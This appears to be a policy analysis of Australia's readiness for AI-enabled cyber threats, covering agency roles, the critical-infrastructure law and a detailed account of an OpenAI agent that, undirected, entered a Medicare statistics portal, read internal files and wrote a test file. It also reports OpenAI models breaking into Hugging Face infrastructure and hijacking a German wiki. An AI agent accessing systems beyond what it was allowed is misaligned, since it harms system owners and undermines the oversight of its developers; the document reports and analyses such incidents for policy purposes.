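Australia is much better prepared for AI-assisted hacking than for unscreened DNA orders. It has a large technical agency that warns likely victims, and a law that puts security duties on the operators of power grids and hospitals. Officials have practised for cyber emergencies. But nearly all of this work protects the targets of attacks. When the threat comes from a commercial AI model, agencies can strengthen the systems it might damage, but they have little power over the company that made it.

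### The threat as officials described it in 2026

On 22 June 2026 the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, warned that frontier models would transform cyber attack and defence. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote. Reuters' *‘Five Eyes’ intelligence alliance warns* (2026) noted that the three-page statement gave few details and mostly repeated standard advice, such as patching faulty software quickly. That advice is still worth repeating. If AI mainly makes familiar attacks faster and cheaper, familiar defences should still work, provided people use them.

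ASD published its annual threat report in October. In the year to June 2026 its cyber security centre responded to 1,524 incidents, up from 1,253 the year before, according to Xinhua's *Australian cyber incident responses up 21 pct year-on-year* (2026). More than a third of them, 576, targeted federal agencies or critical infrastructure. None cut off an essential system. Incidents that targeted national security or "systems of national significance", the infrastructure the government considers most important, fell from 50 to 23.

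The figures do not support defence minister Richard Marles's claim in the foreword that AI had been "the defining force in the cyber threat landscape". Martin (2026) noted in *Australia’s spies are sharing intelligence with hacking targets* that ASD gave no data directly linking AI to faster attacks and that it acknowledged AI had "not introduced new cyber threats". ASD thought better awareness and reporting probably explained the rise in incidents.

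The evidence of what the models themselves can do is stronger. In October governments and companies rushed to fix critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites. Somebody had used a powerful OpenAI model to find the vulnerability, according to The Straits Times' *Australia warns of ‘unprecedented’ AI threat* (2026). Three months earlier, OpenAI's models had broken into part of Hugging Face's infrastructure during a test. So by December 2026 the best models could find serious flaws in mature software and break into a real company's systems. Because these abilities are so new, counts of past incidents are a poor guide to them.

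Marles also mentioned new threats from "the unintended actions of AI agents and model testing", a description that would fit an incident in June, when an OpenAI agent entered a Medicare data portal.

### Who can advise and who can compel

ASD gathers foreign intelligence as well as giving cyber security advice, so it often learns of an attack before the victim does. In 2025–26 it warned organisations of possible malicious activity more than 4,400 times, up almost 80 per cent. Martin reports that more than 1,100 of the warnings drew on secret intelligence that ASD had cleared for release, and that its tip-offs helped victims identify more than 360 incidents. In May, for example, ASD told 340 organisations about flaws in cPanel, a program for managing websites, and more than 60 of them turned out to have had an incident. ASD doesn't say how many recipients acted on its warnings.

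ASD tells victims that it "is not a regulator" and will not pass on their information without consent. This limits its power but also helps the system work, because a company is more likely to call for help if the call cannot lead to a fine.

The National Cyber Security Coordinator brings agencies and victims together after a major incident. The Department of Home Affairs has also delivered 12 response playbooks for particular sectors. Its *2025 Review* (2026) of the cyber strategy credits them with making clear who does what in a crisis. The playbooks go further than anything the government has published for other kinds of AI emergency.

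Enforcement falls to Home Affairs under the SOCI Act and to the regulators of individual industries. For instance, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) wrote to financial services licensees on 8 May 2026 about frontier AI and their cyber defences (Digital Policy Alert, *Securities and Investments Commission issued letter on assessment of frontier AI models*, 2026). The government's sector approach worked as intended here, because ASIC can act against licensees that neglect their obligations and so they have a strong reason to read its letter. But no Australian regulator licenses the developers of the models covered by the letter.

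### Rules for government, advice for everybody else

In May 2026 Home Affairs issued an advisory on frontier AI under the Protective Security Policy Framework, telling federal agencies that they did not need the most advanced models to stay protected. According to Digital Watch's *Australia warns of serious frontier AI cyber risks*, agencies should first comply with existing rules, confirm which executive is accountable for cyber risk, and fix the gaps that an attacker with AI could exploit. Home Affairs expects a "vulnerability storm", in which AI makes old systems and known flaws much more dangerous. In an annex, the Australian Signals Directorate warned that the time attackers need to exploit a flaw was falling from days to hours.

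iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI* described the advisory as mandatory, which is only partly right. In the Department of Home Affairs' *Protective Security Policy Advisories under the PSPF*, officials define advisories as "guidance products" that help agencies apply the framework. Home Affairs uses a separate instrument, called a direction, when it wants to issue a new binding order.

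The binding rules are older than the advisory. They include the Essential Eight, basic measures such as prompt patching, multi-factor authentication and regular backups, which ASD grades from level zero to three. Sparke Helmore's *Cyber security an evergrowing issue* explains that "non-corporate" federal bodies, which include the departments, must reach level two. ASD encourages but does not require everyone else to adopt the measures. In October 2026 it began building on them with new guidance called the ASD Essentials.

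Many agencies have struggled to meet even these rules. iTnews notes that the Australian National Audit Office has faulted agencies over patching and securing their applications. Agencies assess their own compliance each year, and the audit office has told Parliament about their "optimism bias". By June 2025, 99 per cent of the bodies required to join ASD's partnership program had done so, according to iTnews' *Government entities not reporting cyber incidents to ASD*, though the headline suggests that getting them to report incidents has been harder. An advisory that asks agencies to do overdue work more quickly may not achieve much without extra money or some penalty for failure.

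Companies and infrastructure operators get similar but less binding advice. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) published guidance on frontier AI in April, updated it in July and added a version for company boards in August. It advises large organisations to name an executive to take charge of AI risks, check every day which of their services are exposed to the internet, and remove any they do not need. ASD also advises boards to accept brief outages of these services so that staff can patch flaws sooner. Later steps include choosing suppliers with a good security record and considering using AI, under human supervision, to look for flaws in the organisation's own code.

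The advice on outages is a sensible trade-off for most websites, but a hospital or water utility would have to weigh it more carefully, which may be why ASD limits the advice to internet-facing services.

### Which AI data centres the SOCI Act covers

The SOCI Act turns some of this advice into law. Operators of listed assets must register them, report cyber breaches quickly, run a risk management program and follow certain government directions, according to HWL Ebsworth's *Next evolution of the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act*. There are variations between sectors. A data centre comes under the Act as a "critical data storage or processing asset" if it meets four main conditions:

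1. Its owner or operator provides data storage or processing services.
2. The provider uses it "wholly or primarily" to serve governments or the operators of other critical infrastructure.
3. If the customers are infrastructure operators, the service relates to "business critical data", such as large collections of personal information or the information needed to run a power grid.
4. The provider knows that customers use it in this way.

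The Act requires infrastructure operators to take reasonable steps to tell a provider that it is handling their business critical data (Federal Register of Legislation, 2026). This makes it harder for providers to avoid the fourth condition by not asking.

Suppose two data centres in Sydney contain identical computers. One rents almost all of its capacity to two electricity companies and a large hospital network, which run AI models to forecast demand and read medical scans. The other runs a general-purpose chatbot for several million customers. The same electricity companies and hospitals use the chatbot but account for only 3 per cent of its workload.

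| Condition | Data centre for electricity companies and hospitals | Data centre for a public chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Provides storage or processing services | Yes | Probably, since answering a query involves processing the user's data |
| Wholly or primarily serves governments or infrastructure operators | Yes | No |
| Handles business critical data for infrastructure operators | Yes | Perhaps, for a small share of its work |
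| Provider knows about this use | Yes, because the customers must say so | Only in part |
| Covered by the definition | Yes | No |

A failure at the second data centre could disrupt far more people, including the same hospitals. The definition leaves it out because the Act measures a data centre's importance by its main customers. Good Ancestors' *Extending SOCI Act Coverage to AI Infrastructure*, a submission of December 2025, acknowledges that this made sense when companies were moving their own records to somebody else's computers. It makes less sense for a model used across the economy. A data centre that only trains models is even harder to fit into the definition, because it may be building a product for its owner instead of providing a service to anyone.

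Good Ancestors gives a real example, a $7 billion, 550-megawatt campus in Sydney that OpenAI and the data centre company NEXTDC announced that month. The charity thinks the Act would probably not cover the campus, but this depends on who rents the space. NEXTDC's chief executive said it would serve "government, finance, defence, research and enterprise", and if the first three filled most of it, the definition might well apply. The campus could also move in or out of the definition as its contracts changed.

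Lawyers disagree about how far the Act already extends. Astris Law's *SOCI Obligations for Data Centre Operators and Their Suppliers* (2026) warns that it reaches further than most operators assume. The government can also extend the Act's coverage in two ways that Good Ancestors' submission does not discuss. It can make rules that prescribe additional assets, and the minister can declare an individual asset to be critical infrastructure. Both powers have conditions, but a data centre on which millions of people depend would be a natural candidate. The government could therefore probably cover the largest AI data centres in Australia without Parliament changing the definition.

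The Act's definition of a cyber security incident raises a smaller problem. It requires that "a person" cause access to a computer, or interference with one, without being entitled to do so, whether or not anybody can identify that person. A human hacker who uses AI clearly fits this definition. An AI agent that exceeds its instructions fits less clearly, because its user may not have known what it would do. A court might well decide that whoever started the agent caused the access, but a definition that settled the point would help operators decide whether they are legally required to report an incident.

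### What the government can order in a crisis

Parliament strengthened the SOCI Act in November 2024. The *Security of Critical Infrastructure and Other Legislation Amendment (Enhanced Response and Prevention)* (Federal Register of Legislation, 2024) made systems that store an asset's business critical data part of the asset. A hospital operator must now give its patient database the same protection as its wards and machines.

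The amendments also let officials direct an operator to fix a "serious deficiency" in its risk management program. They extended an emergency power that originally covered only cyber incidents to other hazards, including floods and terrorist attacks. Under this power, the home affairs minister can authorise the head of the department to order a company to take or stop a particular action during a serious incident.

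These powers could be very useful in an AI emergency. If an AI system at an electricity company began to shut down substations, Home Affairs could order the company to disconnect it, and that might be enough. But the department could not use the Act to make an American developer repair the model or warn its other customers.

Good Ancestors describes a harder case, in which a foreign attacker rents computers at a Sydney data centre and uses an AI model there to attack Australian banks. ASD traces the attacks to the data centre. The charity argues that the government could not order the centre to stop them, because the centre is not listed as critical infrastructure.

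That conclusion may be too pessimistic. If an incident affects a listed asset such as a bank, the emergency part of the Act appears to allow directions about other assets in critical sectors, which include data processing. The charity's proposed remedy might help less than it expects. The Act's register records who owns and controls an asset, so it probably wouldn't show which customer rented the computers. The data centre would need to check its customers' identities, much as DNA suppliers do when they screen orders.

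### Proposals to bring AI under the Act

Good Ancestors' *Cyber Security Legislative Package* describes the charity's first attempt to put AI into the law, during a parliamentary inquiry that began in October 2024. It asked for AI systems and models to be included in the definition of a data asset, and for "AI crises" to join floods and bushfires as examples in the official explanation of the bill. In its December 2025 submission it proposed two stages:

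- The Act should cover data centres that train or run widely used general-purpose models, whoever their customers are. The test could be the size of the model, the computing power involved or the consequences of a failure.
- The government should then work with industry on a way to cover the models themselves, so that duties fall on developers as well as on the owners of buildings.

The charity cited two foreign precedents for the first stage. Britain designated data centres as critical national infrastructure in September 2024, with thresholds based on capacity. Singapore created a category for digital services whose failure would disrupt many businesses. Singapore's test seems better suited to AI, because a data centre's importance does not always depend on its capacity, and even a small one can run an important AI model.

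The submission went to an independent review of the Act by Jill Slay, who received 50 public submissions and spoke with more than 600 people. The *Independent Review of the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018* (Slay, 2026) found that the Act did not explicitly address AI risks, including dependence on overseas AI services. Adding AI services to the Act's scope was among the main areas of agreement in the consultation. Nicholls's *Submission on the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 review* also listed AI services among the Act's critical gaps. Slay more cautiously recommended that Home Affairs lead an examination of how AI and other new technologies affect the Act, with help from ASD, ASIO and the industry department. She also suggested that the government consider powers to intervene earlier and to ban dangerous technologies or suppliers.

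The government released the review in March 2026, and Home Affairs accepted all six recommendations in principle, according to Mondaq. The department proposed a first set of changes, then in July consulted on a second, which would "modernise and refine sector and asset coverage" and reduce duplication, according to its *Consultation on proposed amendments to streamline and modernise*. The second set would be the obvious place to add AI data centres, but the department's summary does not mention AI by name.

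In November 2026 the Australian Academy of Technological Sciences and Engineering was still asking the government to recognise AI infrastructure as critical. Its report, prepared with the security company Fortinet, also found that Australia had no national measure of infrastructure resilience. Xinhua's *Australia lacks national measure of critical infrastructure resilience* (2026) lists some of what the academy wants to measure, including the length of outages, recovery time and how often one failure causes others. Fortinet has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells security products, but these are sensible things to know before deciding whether the Act works.

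### The case against extending it

The most obvious objection to regulating more assets is cost, because each one needs a risk program, staff to maintain it and somebody to deal with the regulator. But a serious attack could also be expensive. The Australian Institute of Criminology estimated in 2025 that a catastrophic four-week cyber incident could cost the economy $35 billion, and the Department of Home Affairs cites this figure in its review of the cyber strategy. Even a small reduction in that risk might justify a lot of compliance work, but without a measure of resilience it is hard to know whether the work reduces the risk at all.

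Critical infrastructure is already overregulated in places. Slay's first recommendation was to remove duplicated federal regulation from the SOCI Act, and many of the people she consulted wanted to "report once" when something went wrong, instead of sending similar reports to several bodies. An AI data centre that also served banks might have to satisfy the Act, its customers' financial regulators and any future system of mandatory AI incident reporting. Slay also heard that layers of regulation made it harder to invest in Australia, at a time when the government was trying to attract data centres.

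She found that enforcement was also weak. Company boards commonly vouch for their own risk programs, and some firms complained that they were paying to comply while their competitors were not. Adding AI companies to the list before fixing enforcement could create more paperwork without improving security much.

The objection that seems hardest to answer is that Australians use many models that run on computers overseas, and a duty on Australian data centres would not apply to those. The duty might also encourage developers to serve Australian customers from other countries. Slay described a similar problem with infrastructure in remote parts of Australia, which relies on foreign satellite services that the Act does not cover.

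A government needs power over the company itself to get around this. The American government used such power in June 2026, when it ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign access to Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, and the company disabled a version of it, Reuters reported. Australia has no comparable power over an American company. The episode also showed that an Australian hospital or bank could lose a model it relied on because of a decision in Washington.

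These objections are stronger against listing AI models under the Act than against listing large data centres in Australia. The data centres are buildings with known operators, much like the assets the Act already covers, and officials could limit the initial duties to registering, reporting incidents and following emergency directions. For models that run overseas, the Act is more useful for preparing their Australian users. Home Affairs could require a power company to show that it can safely disconnect an AI system and keep working without it, wherever the system's developer is.

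### The missing early warning system

Abigail Bradshaw, the head of ASD, said at a summit in Canberra on 14 September 2026 that Australia needed an early warning system for threats from AI. The country had one for cyber threats, she said, but "we don't yet have it formalized in an AI context", according to Xinhua's *Australia missing early warning system for AI threats* (2026). She wanted intelligence and security agencies to work with AI companies to identify risks early.

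The existing system works because ASD has its own sources. It gathers intelligence on hackers, collects reports from victims and exchanges technical signs of attack with about 450 partner organisations. With AI, developers hold much of the earliest evidence. A developer may know months before release that a model is unusually good at breaking into networks, and its staff can see when a customer starts using it that way or when an agent escapes a test environment. ASD might learn some of this through its own intelligence or from allied governments. Otherwise it depends on companies volunteering the information to it or to the AI Safety Institute, which has no power to demand it either.

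Bradshaw spoke two days after Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for the industry to slow down and for outside evaluators to check that models met safety measures. Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for technology, responded that Australia should not care very much what individual executives said they wanted. "I am not in favor of leaving it to the companies," he said, and he did not want to leave it to the superpowers either.

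## June to November 2026: an OpenAI agent enters a Medicare data portal

On the Monday when Bradshaw called for an early warning system, technicians at Services Australia, which runs Medicare payments, were checking an email OpenAI had sent four days earlier. In it, the company reported that one of its models had got into a government website. Bradshaw's agency heard about it on the Tuesday, and the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the AI Safety Institute heard several days later.

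The most complete public account is Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages. Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, tabled them in Parliament on 23 November 2026 after a request from Senator Fatima Payman.

### What the agent reached

Between about 4 and 5 am Canberra time on Friday 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into non-public parts of the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. Albanese dated the entry to 18 June, which was still the date in the United States. The agent was an internal model without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public products. It had already tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, which compiles national health statistics.

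Nobody at OpenAI had directed the agent to break in. The incident closely resembles Good Ancestors' example of an unauthorised agent action, in which a market-research agent breaks into a confidential database.

OpenAI told Services Australia that the agent had read parts of the service's internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. The company had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records, other personal information or passwords, deleted anything, or kept a way back in. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) quotes the prime minister as saying that "at this stage" officials did not believe the agent had reached personal information.

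*OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026), from the technology site Novaknown, argues that the harm was limited. The portal publishes statistics, and anyone can download Medicare totals from it anonymously. The agent obtained mostly the same kind of data, along with some internal file names. The article also treats Albanese's claim that the agent had written files to the server as unproven, because OpenAI's public account did not support it. OpenAI's email has since confirmed that the agent wrote a file, though only a small test one.

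The harm to privacy seems to have been minor. But Services Australia had not noticed the agent's entry, so this assessment depends a good deal on OpenAI's own records. Others could also have found the weakness that let the agent in, and a criminal might have left something more harmful than a test file.

When Albanese announced the incident, three government systems besides the Medicare portal were potentially compromised, according to Hollingworth (2026) in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*. Five days later, OpenAI named four agencies whose systems its models had accessed in June, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed*. By early October, the company had confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five federal and state government websites. *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI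 Inquiry* (2026), published by the AI incident website Bot Mutiny, refers to a sixth. Much less is public about what the models accessed on the other sites than on the Medicare portal. The state websites also complicate the response, because the federal government's security rules do not bind state agencies.

### Fourteen weeks from entry to announcement

Australians learned of the incident on 24 September, 97 days after it happened. OpenAI accounted for 83 days of the delay and the government for the other 14.

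| Period in 2026 | Length | Who had the information | Duty to pass it on | Main cause of the delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | 54 days at most | OpenAI, in records that its staff had not yet examined | None on an AI developer under Australian law | OpenAI did not notice what its agent had done |
| 12 August to 10 September | 29 days | OpenAI's security team | None on an AI developer under Australian law | OpenAI chose to investigate further first |
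| 10 to 11 September | About 36 hours | Services Australia, in an unread email | The agency's own routine of checking the inbox daily | Ordinary inbox failure |
| 11 to 15 September | 4 days | Services Australia's cyber security staff | Federal rules on managing cyber incidents | A weekend, then technical checks |
| 15 to about 19 September | About 4 days | Services Australia and ASD | Federal incident procedures, which did not suit this kind of case | Divided responsibility |
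| About 19 to 24 September | About 5 days | The Prime Minister's office and the coordinating bodies | Ministers decided when to tell the public | Preparation of the response and announcement |

OpenAI found the incident while searching through billions of past training and evaluation runs. It began the search after its models broke into part of Hugging Face's infrastructure in July. Its security team had recorded the Medicare entry by 12 August, so for up to 54 days the company did not know that its agent had broken into a foreign government's website.

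A reporting law would not have shortened that period, because a company cannot report something it has not noticed. A duty to monitor agents closely while they have internet access might have shortened it, but the public debate in Australia has mostly been about reporting.

For the next 29 days, OpenAI knew about the incident but did not tell Australia. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), relaying reports by the Guardian and TechCrunch, says Richard Marles met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier in September. Marles was acting prime minister at the time and, as defence minister, was also responsible for ASD. He said Altman did not mention the incident. It is unclear whether Altman knew about it.

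No Australian rule required OpenAI to report the breach, so it broke no reporting rule by waiting. The reporting duty in the SOCI Act applies to operators who suffer a breach, not to a developer whose agent causes one.

European law is stricter. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents within 15 days, and the most severe within two, according to Fortune (2026). Counting from 12 August, a 15-day limit would have expired on 27 August, two weeks before OpenAI wrote to Services Australia. But the agent's entry into the Medicare portal might not have counted as a serious incident, because it seems to have hurt nobody.

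Some evidence suggests that such a duty affects what companies do. In early September the European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent it an incident report about a German wiki that the company's agents had hijacked, but it would not say when the report arrived. The United States has no comparable law. After the Hugging Face incident, two members of Congress asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases, and one of them said the company had refused to answer.

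Services Australia was already repairing the weakness by 14 September, four days after OpenAI's email. If the company had written on 12 August, repairs could probably have begun about a month earlier. No evidence has emerged that anyone else used the weakness in the meantime.

### From the inbox to the Prime Minister's office

OpenAI's email arrived at 2.42 am on Thursday 10 September, at an address where the public can send Services Australia tips about cyber security. That is a normal place for an independent researcher to report a flaw, but OpenAI's own model had already used this one. OpenAI disclosed this and offered a briefing and supporting evidence, but its email described the matter as a "security vulnerability", and Services Australia handled it as one.

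Staff found the message at 2.12 pm on Friday, during what the agency called a "daily sweep" of the inbox. The email had arrived before dawn on Thursday, so staff probably missed it that day or did not look. The delay is more surprising because Services Australia's security operations centre works around the clock. But this was an ordinary administrative failure with no particular connection to AI, since it would have delayed a warning about any flaw. The agency could fix it by having the night shift read the inbox.

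The agency began validating the report on Monday 14 September. That day Garrett McDonald, its chief information security officer, gave other technology executives "an initial heads-up" about a possible vulnerability. Analysts worked through the night and confirmed the vulnerability on Tuesday with help from penetration testers, who look for weaknesses by attacking their own organisation's systems.

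Services Australia told ASD on the same day. The Australian National Audit Office lists four policies in the federal security framework that set out how agencies must manage cyber incidents, and Services Australia appears to have followed the usual process. Waiting over a weekend is understandable after an unverified tip about a statistics website, but it is harder to defend if the sender has said that its own AI model already got into the site.

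At this point two capable technical bodies knew what had happened. The Prime Minister's office, the Coordinator, the National Office of Cyber Security and the AI Safety Institute did not find out until nine days after OpenAI's email, which was about four days after Services Australia confirmed the flaw.

Divided responsibility best explains this part of the delay. ASD, the Coordinator and the AI Safety Institute belong to three different portfolios. Services Australia was repairing its website, and ASD had the report it needed to give technical help. Neither was responsible for working out what it meant that a leading AI company had failed to notice one of its agents entering a government system, or whether the same thing had happened elsewhere. The AI Safety Institute was the obvious body to ask, and part of its job was to recognise when such incidents were important, but nobody told it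 about this one until other officials had recognised its importance themselves.

Services Australia was also slow to question OpenAI. It first asked for details on 22 September, 11 days after staff read the company's offer of a briefing. If it had asked earlier, it might have learned of the three other affected agencies sooner, since OpenAI was able to name them a week later.

None of the government's delays is known to have caused harm. The agent had finished its work in June, so four days of confusion in September made very little difference. If the agent had still been active or copying itself to other systems, four days would have been a long time for the responsible officials not to know.

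In the days before the announcement, government staff worried that OpenAI would make the incident public before they were ready. Albanese then disclosed it in a speech to the United Nations and told Altman he was disappointed by how long the company had taken.

### OpenAI's apology and evidence to Parliament

In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), a statement dated 28 September, OpenAI apologised for the unauthorised access and for its response. It had wanted to finish its investigation before giving the agencies a detailed account, but accepted that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. It offered to help Australia develop practical ways for developers and governments to disclose such incidents. The company also set up an Australian taskforce on AI and cyber risk.

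On 6 October, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered questions from Parliament's Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence in Sydney. Altman did not attend (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*). The committee's chair, Labor MP Jo Briskey, called the incident "utterly unacceptable".

According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026), Kwon said that the company had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts before it spoke to anybody affected. This reason has some merit, since a hasty warning can be wrong, and OpenAI eventually notified more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents in which its agents had done things their users did not intend. But a company can send a short warning first and the details later. Kwon accepted this, saying OpenAI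 had learned to inform people "even with partial information" and to make sure that several parts of government heard.

Kwon agreed that the Medicare breach might never have come to light if OpenAI had not reported it, even though he described the entry as "not super-sophisticated". In 2024 auditors had already found that Services Australia's arrangements for managing cyber incidents were only "partly effective" and that it was not well placed to keep working after a major breach, according to GovTech Review's *Some agencies unprepared for a significant cyber incident* (2024).

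Kwon suggested that Australian organisations should invest more in protecting their websites. The advice is probably right, since people with worse intentions can use similar agents, though it is awkward coming from OpenAI, whose agent had just broken into an Australian website. CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026) reported that the government had already ordered departments to urgently review the security of their outdated computer systems.

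The size of OpenAI's search shows why governments depend on developers for information about such incidents. The company was spending more than US$500,000 a day and using about 7,000 processors to review some 50 petabytes of data for other incidents. Anthropic had also searched, and Dave Orr, its head of safeguards, told the committee that it had found no unauthorised contact with Australian government systems. That may well be correct, but no Australian body has the power to check it.

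Both companies told the committee that they would welcome mandatory reporting of AI incidents. Their support is useful, but it commits them to little until the government decides what counts as an incident and when the time limit for reporting begins. A rule that required companies to report only after they had finished investigating would have allowed the delay in this case.

The government was also considering whether the entry had broken Australian law. Kwon described the entry as accidental, which may matter a great deal because the serious hacking offences generally require intent or knowledge.

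### What the rapid review found

The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) set out the scope of its rapid review on the day of the announcement. Under PM&C's *Terms of Reference*, the review would determine whether existing laws, governance and information-sharing suited a cyber incident involving AI. It covered five subjects:

- rules for reporting AI-driven incidents and weaknesses that AI discovers, including thresholds and channels
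- roles, responsibilities and escalation within the federal government
- the duties of AI companies to notify the government and cooperate during an incident
- whether current offences, penalties and enforcement are enough to deter such incidents
- ways to protect government networks from AI-related weaknesses.

The Coordinator, ASD, the AI Safety Institute and Services Australia took part in the review. So did the new Office of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). These bodies knew the facts, and the government released recommendations within seven weeks. But they were also examining their own conduct, much as the National Office of Cyber Security had done after the MediSecure attack. PM&C was not neutral either, because it maintains the crisis framework. The tabled emails therefore provide a valuable separate record of who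 knew what and when.

On 10 November the government published and accepted the review's 18 recommendations but withheld the findings they were based on. PM&C has since published the report. One of the recommendations was to consider mandatory reporting, though EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) noted that this created no new duty and set no start date.

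The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet found the timing and method of OpenAI's first disclosure inadequate, but described the company's cooperation since then as constructive. It wanted the government to demand major improvements in how AI companies report incidents.

Its main finding about the government was that incident procedures were well designed and tested for malicious cyber activity, but not for recognising and handling a novel incident of this kind. Officials were unsure whether the incident was novel, or how novel it was. As a result, nobody across government considered its wider implications for policy, regulation and strategy early enough. The department concluded that technical agencies needed to share information more quickly with the Coordinator and others, so that decision-makers could respond when an incident was of significant public interest.

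The dates support this finding. Services Australia and ASD each took useful action once they knew, but the news still took about four more days to reach the people responsible for coordination. The crisis framework's cyber arrangements cover AI agents, so officials already had a category for the incident, but they had no reason to treat it differently from a routine website flaw. A standing instruction to tell the Coordinator and the AI Safety Institute whenever an AI system enters a government network without permission would probably have prevented most of that delay, and would not have needed an Act of Parliament.

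The department's praise for the procedures on malicious activity may be accurate about how officials respond to a known attack, but it is less convincing as a description of the whole system. The agent got into a federal website, wrote a file there and left without the agency noticing, and a malicious intruder would have had no reason to send an email afterwards.

The review covered more than hacking. The department expected AI to change the likelihood and severity of many kinds of emergency, and said every agency that leads a crisis response should reassess its plans. The Medicare incident could not test those plans because it never came close to being a crisis. The department also recommended familiar precautions for government systems, such as replacing old technology and taking services off the internet where possible, as well as more use of AI in defence.

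The department went further on the companies themselves than the National AI Plan had 11 months earlier. It reasoned that because the market rewards developers for building more capable systems quickly, regulation should create equally strong incentives for safety, with meaningful consequences for harmful conduct. It still saw close cooperation with industry as the foundation, because developers know the most about what their models can do. OpenAI's 29 days of silence are the best evidence for adding a legal duty to that cooperation, since better coordination in Canberra could not have shortened them.

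The department agreed with those who thought the immediate damage was small, and thought the incident mattered mainly for what it revealed about Australia's preparedness. It also expected more such incidents, partly because OpenAI and Anthropic had since disclosed comparable ones overseas. Officials may have less time to respond to the next one. This time, the agent had left the Medicare portal nearly three months before anyone in the government heard of it, so officials did not have to find the right person at OpenAI and persuade them to shut the agent down.

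## Why these risks fall between departments

If the agent had still been active, no Australian agency would have been responsible for asking OpenAI to stop it, or had the power to force OpenAI to do so. Agencies were responsible for other parts of the work, so it helps to look at each risk and each task separately.

The table shows who had each of the five tasks on 24 September 2026, the day Albanese disclosed the incident. "Shared" means two or more bodies had the task. "None found" means no known public document gives the task to anybody, although a classified one might.

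| Risk | Assess | Set policy | Compel | Respond | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber misuse | Shared: ASD, AI Safety Institute | Home Affairs | Likely targets: Home Affairs, industry regulators. Hackers: police. AI developers: none found | Home Affairs, through the National Cyber Security Coordinator, with ASD | Shared: Cyber Incident Review Board, National Office of Cyber Security |
| Biological misuse | Shared: Home Affairs' synthetic biology group, AI Safety Institute, intelligence agencies | Shared: agriculture, health, Home Affairs | Importers: agriculture. Laboratories: health. Attackers: police. AI developers: none found | Shared: health, agriculture or Home Affairs, depending on the event | None found |
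| Loss of control | Shared: AI Safety Institute, ASD | Shared: industry, Home Affairs | Operators of critical infrastructure: Home Affairs. AI developers: none found | Home Affairs for a cyber incident; otherwise the National Emergency Management Agency by default | None found |
| Modified open-weight models | AI Safety Institute | Industry, as part of technology policy | People who commit crimes with them: police. AI developers: none found | Whichever body handles the resulting harm | None found |

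The audit office can examine how any federal agency handled a crisis, whatever caused it. The review column covers the narrower job of finding out what an AI model did and whether its developer should have prevented it. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) took on that job for the Medicare incident, but only after the government commissioned a special review.

Nearly every task in the cyber row has an owner, and the other three rows have more gaps. Under "compel", Australian law covers people who misuse AI and organisations it might harm, but no body in any row has a power designed to control AI developers.

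An AI crisis would have a leader from the start, even if it fitted none of the specific hazards listed in the crisis framework, which the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet maintains. The list includes an entry for a "novel or ambiguous hazard", and the emergency management minister and the National Emergency Management Agency lead the response to such a hazard until the government chooses someone more suitable. But the entry covers only hazards that nobody anticipated and that no existing plan can deal with. That may exclude loss of control of AI, which the government has been writing about since 2024. Officials would probably not let the wording stop them, though they might lose time arguing about whether the cyber plan applied instead.

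### Duties follow sectors and harms

As Good Ancestors argued in 2025, Australia assigns most of these duties by sector or by type of harm, and a general-purpose model does not fit within any one of these categories. In its response to the Senate committee, the Australian Government (2026) accepted that AI "cuts across all sectors and Government portfolios" and concluded that departments needed to coordinate.

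Which minister leads the response to a biological incident depends on the kind of incident. The health minister leads for a human epidemic, the agriculture minister for a disease of livestock or crops, and the home affairs minister for a terrorist attack. In the first days of an outbreak, officials may not know whether anybody caused it deliberately, let alone whether an AI model helped. The response to a modified open-weight model likewise depends entirely on what somebody does with it.

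The cyber row is the best evidence against this explanation. Hacking also affects every sector, yet it has a lead minister, a coordinator, a national plan and a review board. The Australian National Audit Office found that the government added cyber incidents to the crisis framework after a review of crises showed that roles were unclear. The government could do the same for AI. According to a commentary in The Strategist, China's national emergency plan of February 2025 already lists AI security alongside earthquakes and cyber attacks. The sector system explains why no department acquired these tasks automatically, but not why nobody was responsible for them a year after the experts' warning.

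Critics also say that technology-neutral law applies only after somebody has been harmed. This criticism fits the cells where the police are the only body with any power, because an investigation usually needs a crime or at least a suspect. The delay matters most for biological attacks and loss of control, where the first case could be catastrophic.

But technology-neutral law can also prevent harm. The agriculture department issues permits before synthetic DNA enters the country, and the SOCI Act requires a power company to manage its risks before anybody attacks it. Both laws apply whether or not AI is involved. Parliament could require anyone who sells a product capable of mass harm to test it first, without mentioning AI. The gaps have more to do with whom Australian laws bind than with when they take effect.

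### Expertise in one portfolio, policy in another, developers abroad

Home Affairs' policy staff, the AI Safety Institute's testers and ASD's technicians work in three portfolios. This division accounts for the shared cells under "assess" and contributed to the delay in passing on news of the Medicare incident.

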